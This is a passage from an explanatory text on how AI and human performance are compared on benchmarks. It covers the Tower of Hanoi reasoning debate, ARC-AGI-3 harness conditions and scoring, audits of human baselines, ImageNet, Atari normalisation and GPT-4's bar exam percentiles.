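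The less demanding format gave higher scores, and the gain was largest for models that were small or had little training. This pattern is more informative than the gain alone. Suppose two models both assign the better sentence a higher probability in 90% of pairs. When asked directly which sentence is better, the larger model always interprets the question correctly, while the smaller one does so half the time and otherwise picks at random. The larger model then scores 90% and the smaller one 70%. Comparing the probabilities instead gives both models 90%, so the easier format helps only the model that had trouble with the question.

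An easier format can also make a task demand less of the ability being tested. Recognising the answer to an analogy is easier than producing it, just as a pupil who cannot recall the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick it from two names. The grammar test has less of this problem because the model compares the same two sentences in both formats. Comparisons with humans are harder still, because nobody can read a person's probabilities directly. A researcher who uses a model's probabilities must either find a human measure that also avoids asking a question, such as reading times, or accept that the formats differ.

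### Counting in a strange alphabet

Taylor Webb's group attributed the models' poor results on letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, where people's scores stayed high, to trouble with counting. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection by testing whether the models could identify the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet. The stronger models mostly could, so an inability to read the alphabet doesn't explain their failures, at least on puzzles that need only a single step to the next letter.

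Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied with an experiment that let GPT-4 write and run code while it worked on puzzles of this kind. It could then solve them in alphabets that were new to it. They concluded that GPT-4 did have a general capacity for analogy.

The result rules out the simplest form of the opposing view, that GPT-4 could only repeat patterns from its training text. Nobody had told the model which rule linked the example strings, and a program that converts letters to positions doesn't find it. The result doesn't show whether the code also solved part of the puzzle, for instance by trying several rules and keeping the one that fitted.

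Comparing easier and harder puzzles would help to settle this. Two puzzles could use the same shuffled alphabet and the same structure, with the last letter moving on by one place in the first and by four in the second. If counting was the obstacle, code should help a great deal with the second puzzle and very little with the first. If code helped equally with both, it would probably be helping with something other than counting.

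### Long answers

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the "reasoning" models of the time, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, failed on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

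The models had to list every move, and one wrong move meant failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small towers, began to fail around seven or eight disks and almost never solved ten. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. The team took this as a sign of a basic limit on such models' reasoning. The team tested no people, so the paper has no human baseline for writing out a thousand moves without a mistake.

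Critics answered that the test measured how much a model can write. Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that named an AI model as co-author. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the objection is still worth checking with a calculation. Suppose each move takes ten tokens to write down, and a model may write 64,000 tokens in all and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

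| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

On these figures, the limit makes the puzzle impossible with 13 or more disks. It can't explain failures at eight or ten disks, where the model had room to write out the answer several times. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stopped and wrote that the list was getting too long. This may explain some failures below the limit. If so, a model allowed to give its answer in short instalments should do much better.

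Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried that in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the tower a few moves at a time, and the models still struggled at around eight disks. So the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle at that size, though slips may have been. The last column of the table shows how a very small error rate per move can produce what looks like a sudden collapse, just as the person in the worked example lost a third of their correct answers to 20 steps of easy arithmetic. But slips alone wouldn't make a model write out less of its reasoning on harder puzzles.

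Apple's team also tried putting a method for solving the tower in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. They failed at about the same size as before. Supplying the method should have helped if finding it had been the obstacle, so the failure lay in carrying out a long procedure exactly. Whether that counts against a model's reasoning depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. A slip on move 400 wouldn't show that a person who knows the method can't reason, but it would matter to an employer who needs all 1,023 moves to be correct.

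Another of Apple's puzzles, the river crossing, had a plainer fault in that some cases had no solution. Several client-and-bodyguard pairs have to cross in a small boat, and no client may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is present. With three seats in the boat, six or more pairs can't all get across, but the team included such cases and counted them as failures. Removing them is easy to accept, because no player could have solved them. The correction doesn't change the results on smaller puzzles, where the models failed with as few as three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves.

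When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because a large puzzle can be easy. Puzzles with more than five pairs need a boat with at least four seats, which allows a simple routine that always works: take two pairs over, bring one pair back, and repeat. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 moves but almost no thought, while the 11-move puzzle with a two-seat boat requires real searching. A good test of the length explanation would give the same model both puzzles.

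Lawsen proposed letting models answer the Tower of Hanoi with a program that prints the moves, and reported that several models could do this for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The model no longer has to list every move itself, but this change goes too far if the aim is to test planning, because the program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model can supply it from memory.

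Researchers can test whether an aid gives too much help by giving it to a player who lacks the target ability. Someone who can't reason about word problems will still fail them with a calculator, so the calculator supplies only arithmetic. But someone who has never thought about the Tower of Hanoi can solve it by running a finished program. When a player without the ability can succeed by using the aid, success with the aid isn't evidence of the ability.

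In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. Its harness called a small language model separately for each move, gave it the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, and had several copies vote. The result shows that systems built from language models can carry out a long procedure exactly, and that much of the earlier failure depended on making one model do everything in one go. But a short script with no language model could follow the same rule, so the result is evidence of reliable execution, not of planning. Current models can write and run that script themselves, so the number of disks hardly matters to anyone who only needs the puzzle solved.

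## ARC-AGI-3, one test scored under several sets of conditions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions, and compared how many moves AI systems and people needed to work them out. It built games that no player had seen before so that memorised methods, such as the textbook solution to the Tower of Hanoi, would not help. ARC Prize, the AI companies and independent teams have since run the games under several sets of conditions, and one model's score changed by as much as 80 points between conditions.

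### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. The public games have six to ten levels each. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

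*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper, lists what the designers left out of the games: letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues had found that people rely heavily on familiar pictures when playing an ordinary video game. The ARC-AGI-3 games draw only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some of them pursue goals. Someone who has played video games also knows that they probably control one of the shapes, though a language model has read a great deal about video games too.

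ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set, and uses the other 55 for an annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as official, because a program can score high on them without being good at the games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

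### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. (The technical paper reports 486 people, across 414 candidate games.) Each person got one attempt at each game and didn't know the study was related to AI. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved, and got through about nine games per session.

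ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. It revised or dropped any candidate game that fell short, so the 100% follows from how the games were chosen and is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. All ten people who tried the public game r11l solved it, but only two of 12 solved sp80 and two of 14 solved bp35. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

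Some of those attempts may have failed because people gave up too soon. Staff asked people to wrap up a game after 20 minutes, but half of the unsuccessful attempts in the whole study lasted less than six minutes. A person earning $5 a game has a reason to abandon a hard one and try the next. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with hardly any effort, but more determined players might still have solved more than 42%.

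An AI system has to attempt every game itself, while the human score of 100% combines the successes of hundreds of people. OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average tester would score 48% under the official scoring rule.

### How the score works

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the machine took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)².

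If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it earns 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. Squaring the ratio makes the rule harsh on trial and error, since without it a machine that took twice as many actions would still earn 50%. A level the machine doesn't finish earns nothing. ARC Prize limits the score for any level to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate a game. (The formula printed in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.)

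Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of one and the last a weight of six, out of a total of 21. A system that completes only the first five levels can therefore score at most 15/21, or 71%, however few actions it takes.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions on each level. ARC Prize found that this could reward luck, because in at least one level an early blind choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. It therefore changed the baseline to the median player's number of actions. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 40, a machine that takes 40 scores 25% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one.

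ARC Prize found that this change, together with raising the limit from 100% to 115%, added only about half a point to both human and AI scores across the whole test. The small gain for AI is weak evidence of how much later systems would gain. The new rule was in place by April 2026, when the leading models scored below 1%. A level that a model can't finish earns nothing against either baseline, so a model that finishes most levels could gain more.

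The median also covers only the people who completed the level, so a machine that matches the "median human" on the hardest levels is matching some of the best people who tried. When the number of people who completed a level is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two in the middle. Two of 14 people completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the second-best player's result. In 13 of the 25 public games, five people or fewer reached the end, so the baseline for the last level is the second- or third-best result of at least ten players. On r11l, by contrast, it comes from the middle of the whole group.

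Another rule, which may put models at a disadvantage, stops them once they have taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize does this to save money and considers the effect negligible, because a model that slow could earn at most 4% for that level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the second level cannot attempt the later ones, which carry most of the weight in the score. People had a time limit instead and could use as many actions as they liked.

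### What the model could remember

At the release in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize gave every model the same plain harness, with no tools. It told each model that it was playing a game and should win, showed it each grid as text, and carried its written reply over to the next turn. The technical paper justifies this setup by comparing the model to a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the games and needs no special equipment to solve them.

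By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which the company still found puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in private before it replies, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

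The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 past screens. People need around 50 actions for a single level of one public game.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old text with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of what happened earlier. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model wrote only a sixth as much text, so the gain didn't come from letting it think for longer. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the harder semi-private games, but because the games differed, the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

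François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted OpenAI's main point. The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. Its *Standard* harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

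| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

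The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is more than 35 points at every setting. The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a great deal in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct the game there before each move. In the Standard harness, the model even did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which that harness keeps.

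### Which conditions are fairer

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way of comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. A plain interface also makes it easier to check what the score measures, because outsiders can read the notes a model carries forward but not the private reasoning that a company's own system preserves.

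The objection is that the same software can affect models differently. When the harness deletes earlier reasoning, a model trained to build on that reasoning loses more than one that habitually writes everything down. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but isn't obviously part of learning an unfamiliar game.

The Provider Adapter is closer to what people had, because a person in the test centre remembered why they had made their last move, and ordinary memory doesn't count as an aid. But neither harness matches the human conditions exactly. People had no paper, while even the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes. A model can also reread an old grid cell by cell while the grid remains in its context (the text it can see at once), which is hard for people to do.

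An experimenter could also test people under the machine's limit, as Firestone recommends. In a relay, each person would make one move, write a note for the next player and leave. If the relays solved far fewer games than people playing alone, the difference would show how much the Standard harness handicaps a player. If they did nearly as well, it would be harder to blame the harness for the low scores in it.

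The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in criticizing the higher figure. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of memory, and on the easier public games. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory let Astra use an ability that Sol had to a much smaller degree. A harness that replays human moves, by contrast, does produce the score without the model.

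### Fewer actions, but perhaps more thought

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at max effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. It observed that a leading model generally needs about as few actions as people do once it understands how a game works, and that only systems that try moves more or less blindly still waste actions.

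This result is stronger than a high completion rate, because the baseline on late levels comes from unusually able players. But the rule measures efficiency only by counting moves in the game, and ignores everything a player does between them. Chollet defined intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system acquires skill. The number of moves is a reasonable measure of how much experience of the game the system needed, but not of how much thinking it needed.

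People had good reason to try actions before working out what they would do. If pressing an unknown key takes half a second and working out its effect from the picture takes a minute, someone with 90 minutes and a bonus for each game solved should press the key. On Griffiths's account of rational reasoning, the extra action would be a sensible choice rather than a sign of slow learning. Like the people, the model wasn't told that actions would count, but it faced no session deadline, and time spent reasoning didn't lower its score.

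ARC Prize could measure the effect by testing a second group of people, who would lose part of their bonus for each action. If the second group used far fewer actions than the first, part of the machine's lead came from what ARC Prize had paid people to do. In the existing recordings, some participants restarted a level they had worked out to solve it more efficiently, so at least some cared about efficiency without being paid for it.

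The machine was also much more expensive. At $18,817 for 55 games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a person at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the machine cost roughly 27 times as much, although many of the human attempts failed. ARC Prize also gives a much lower human figure based on energy, which it regards as the closer comparison with AI. A brain running on 20 watts for 90 minutes uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or 0.067 cents per game. But the price of using a model covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, so it is more comparable to a person's wage than to the cost of powering a brain.

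Practice is harder to assess. People saw each game for the first time, and the models did too, as far as ARC Prize could arrange it. But a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning referred to green by its correct code, 3, although nothing in the prompt had mentioned that code.

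A model that had practised on imitations of the public ARC-AGI-3 games should do better on those than on the private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, but the public games are also easier, so the difference is weak evidence of practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's jump to 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning, though scores alone can't rule out that practice contributed.

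### The results at the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026. The table doesn't state which harness produced each score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard harness scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, from the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

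| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's main table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Faisal attributes the higher scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to the Provider Adapter. The same is almost certainly true of Claude Fable 5.2, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only these two harnesses.

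The choice of harness therefore changes the order of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points when each uses its developer's memory features, but trails it by 11 in the Standard harness. The near-perfect scores also don't show some differences in ability, because a game's score can't exceed 100%. A model that uses half the human number of actions on every level gets the same 100% as one that matches the human number.

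After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, ARC Prize said the system had surpassed people on this measure of action efficiency, but that this was not proof of AGI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, which much of ordinary life lacks. By December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was developing a successor test about creating new ideas, which it hoped to launch early in 2027.

### Models that write their own tools

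Other teams let models write and run code while they play. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness in which a model could use Python to search its record of past screens and moves. They designed it around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a version of tr87, a game that half the human players solved, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the plain harness and 97.1% in Duke's. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% in both harnesses.

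*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that models could read the grids well enough, since the same model went from nothing to nearly full marks on the same text. This is convincing for tr87, but models may still have trouble reading the grids in other games. The second is that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The evidence for this is mixed, because the Duke team's harness worked on tr87, and the team hadn't designed it around that game either.

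ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gave the model a protected space for running code. In the public game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its study had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

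A tool may supply a side skill or part of the ability being tested, depending on who makes it. A ready-made route finder would do some of the planning that the game is meant to test. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules before it could write a useful program, and writing the program showed that it had understood them. But once the program existed, a computer could search thousands of routes without error, which no person can do in their head. Letting the model write code but not run it would help to separate its understanding of the rules from the computer's search.

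With tools, much smaller systems also do well. In the annual competition, entries run without internet access on limited hardware. A small open model won the first milestone prize in June. According to ARC Prize (2026), it treats each game as an interactive coding problem. Faisal reports that the model's makers, Tufa Labs, later won the 2026 competition with 72.56%.

Another entry reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, according to *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). The agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context fills up.

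That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, though on a different set of games. The smaller model had files and working programs while the larger one had only its notes, so the scores don't show that the smaller model is better at learning new games. Its human counterpart would be a programmer with a computer and a notebook, and ARC Prize's study tested nobody under those conditions.

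## Audits of the human scores that benchmarks report

ARC Prize published enough detail about its human tests for outsiders to calculate that participants had finished only 42% of the public games they tried. Most benchmarks come with much less detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between people and models.

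To make the review systematic, they drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, describes the faults the review found as pervasive. They include small samples, *convenience samples* (whoever was easiest to recruit), different questions for people and models, and scores with no estimate of their uncertainty.

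When a human study is poorly documented, readers can't tell whether it was done well. Of the 101 image benchmarks that *HumanVQA* audited, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test. *HumanVQA* also measured how much one missing detail, the viewing conditions, can change a human score. A hundred people online answered two-choice questions about images from ten benchmarks. They got 67% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the human score from the brief viewing, but only six beat the score from the unlimited viewing.

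A comparison can be unfair to people even when they have unlimited time. V\*, a benchmark about fine detail in large pictures, reports a human score of 99%. The HumanVQA participants scored only 61% on a sample of V\* questions, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each picture at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. HumanVQA recommends letting people zoom in on such questions, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

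*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers describe the people who took the test, how they recruited them and how they got them to perform well. If developers have no human baseline, it recommends that they explain why and offer some other comparison.

### Different questions, scoring and pay

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of how well a program understands English. By 2023 the best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that on almost all ten, people had answered only a small part of the test that the systems took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total. They scored 89.0%, and the best system scored 92.4%. A random sample of questions doesn't favour either side, but with only 100 questions, chance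 could easily move the human score by six points in either direction, which is more than the system's 3.4-point lead.

On most of the tests, the human score came from a majority vote among several people, usually five, who each answered every question. If each of the five is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% would then beat each of the five people but score below the human baseline. Voting improves the score less when people tend to make the same mistakes. On SuperGLUE's test of word meanings, by contrast, the human score is an average of individual results.

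SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, used a third method to score people. It compared one person's answer to each question with the answers other people had given. Tedeschi and colleagues think this probably makes people look worse than they are, since two readers can reasonably mark slightly different phrases as the answer.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One SuperGLUE question asks what affects the motion of a moving object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader who gives both the same answer gets one wrong. A system trained on similar questions can sometimes exploit flaws in how people wrote them. In several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. The question writers had often used words such as "not" when they needed a contradiction, and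 the systems had learned to associate those words with contradictions.

Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay led to poor answers, but the pay and the questions both changed from test to test, so the scores don't show how much pay alone mattered. They also acknowledge that none of these faults shows that people were better than the systems.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend testing people and programs on the same questions, or at least on questions of the same type and difficulty. They demonstrated this with 134 people recruited online and a standard image-recognition network. Both had to learn six kinds of object, five from five pictures each and the sixth from a single picture, and then sort new pictures by kind. The objects were computer-generated so that nobody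 could have seen them before. People also saw blurred reminders of each kind, because the experiment wasn't meant to test their memory.

| Objects to recognise | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

A comparison can mislead when people and the network answer different questions. If the researchers had tested people on the easy objects and the network on the hard ones, with five examples of each, people would have seemed 15 points better, even though the network was almost eight points better than people on the hard objects. Cowley and colleagues point out that the match in their study still wasn't perfect, because people may have compared each new picture directly with the blurred reminders.

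### What a handful of people can show

Suppose five people take a test and score 72, 80, 85, 88 and 95, an average of 84. A machine scores 90. How sure can we be that it beats the average person?

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time. For a small sample it is

average ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*,

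where *n* is the number of people, *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how much their scores differ) and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. Here *s* is 8.6 and *t* is 2.78, so the interval is 84 ± 10.7, or roughly 73 to 95. The machine's 90 could be well above the true average or somewhat below it. With 50 people whose scores varied as much, the interval would be about 84 ± 2.5, and the machine would clearly be ahead.

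Giving the same five people a longer test wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from differences between them. The formula also doesn't correct for a biased sample, so if the five are the researcher's doctoral students, the interval describes people like them.

### One person's score on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its best-known contest, programs sorted them into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and failed only if all five were wrong. In 2015 Microsoft announced that a system had surpassed people at this task for the first time, with an error rate of 4.94% compared with 5.1% for humans.

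The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a test of two expert annotators. One practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong. The other practised on only 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 contest, had error rates of 6.8% and 5.8% on the same two sets of images, higher than the first annotator's and lower than the second's. Karpathy, who wrote the program the annotators used, described 5.1% as the best annotator's result after a lot of training.

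Microsoft's lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to about two images in 1,500. Chance variation in which images the annotator saw gives the 5.1% a confidence interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, far wider than the lead. That interval doesn't account for the choice of annotator, which made a difference of seven percentage points. Some of that difference was probably due to practice. Nearly half of the less practised annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000.

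Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year on a better comparison for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They had people relabel 40,000 images to allow several correct answers per image, then tested five trained people. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, which suggests that Microsoft's announcement was about five years early. On the 590 object categories, which exclude dog breeds and other animals, people were still 4% ahead of the best model on ImageNet and 10% ahead on a newer set of images. Telling apart dozens of dog breeds depends partly on memory, so whether to include them depends on whether the comparison is meant to measure vision or knowledge of dogs.

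### A tester or a world record on Atari

Researchers who train programs to play old Atari video games have to combine results from about 60 games with very different scoring. They usually convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) ÷ (human − random),

where "agent" is the program's score and "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A program that plays no better than chance gets 0%, and one that equals the human gets 100%.

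The human in most papers was the tester whose scores accompanied an early learning program called DQN. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call this a beginner's baseline and propose using world records instead. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scores 1.5, the tester scored 30.5 and the world record is 864. Their own program, Rainbow-IQN, scored 175.47. Against the tester, that is

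(175.47 − 1.5) ÷ (30.5 − 1.5) = 173.97 ÷ 29 ≈ 600%.

Against the record, it is

(175.47 − 1.5) ÷ (864 − 1.5) = 173.97 ÷ 862.5 ≈ 20%.

Across the whole set of games, the same change lowered the median score of an earlier program, Rainbow, from about 200% against the tester to 4.2% against the records.

The formula can also give absurd results when the human barely beats random play. In Video Pinball, random play scores about 15,721 and the tester 17,668, so every 1,947 points above random play adds 100%. On that scale the world record is about 4.6 million percent. One such game can dominate an average, so Toromanoff and colleagues put more weight on the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also compares programs with world records, but caps the scores.

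World records also have problems as a baseline. A record is the best result anyone has registered, sometimes after hours of play, while many earlier studies stopped the program after 30 minutes. Rainbow-IQN beat none of the records with a five-minute limit and four with no limit. It had also practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours. On a scale where the Breakout record is 100%, the tester scores only 3%. A program at 20% can therefore be far better than an ordinary player and far worse than the best one, which a reader could not learn from either percentage alone.

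### Four groups of lawyers and would-be lawyers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400. The examiners don't publish percentiles for this exam, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the claim to figures from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the people:

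| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February sitting | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July sitting | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last drop comes from leaving out people who fail. Of every 100 people sitting for the first time, about 62 score below GPT-4, and about 31 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 31 are among the 69 who pass, so GPT-4 outscores about 45% of those who pass (31 ÷ 69).

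The percentiles for first-timers are estimates, since Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve. The essay results are even less reliable, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were the model's.

All four rows can be correct because each measures something different. The last row shows how GPT-4 compared with qualified lawyers on this exam. GPT-4 would have passed regardless of its percentile, because its score of 298 is above the 270 needed to pass.

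How the model was prompted mattered as much as which people it was compared with. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with only an instruction to answer, it got 70.9% right. With an explanation of the task and some worked examples, it got 79.5%. This moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed, a bigger change than the one from switching the comparison group between people who sat the exam in February and those who passed.

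### Outdated and badly set-up models

A researcher who tests a weak model, or a strong one with poor instructions, can make AI systems look worse than they are. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for this problem in 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the best one available to the public at the time of the test, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could rate, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about four points a year.

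The true gap may be smaller. Only 18% of the papers with full text available gave the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the other dates. In the 746 rated papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Either researchers who report dates also choose better models, or the estimated dates are too late, which would make models look more outdated than they were when tested.

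Their figures on settings don't depend on those dates. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Small losses from several settings can add up. If each of nine settings, such as a lack of tools or a poor prompt, reduces a model's capability by 5%, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its capability. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that this calculation is only an illustration, because real settings interact.

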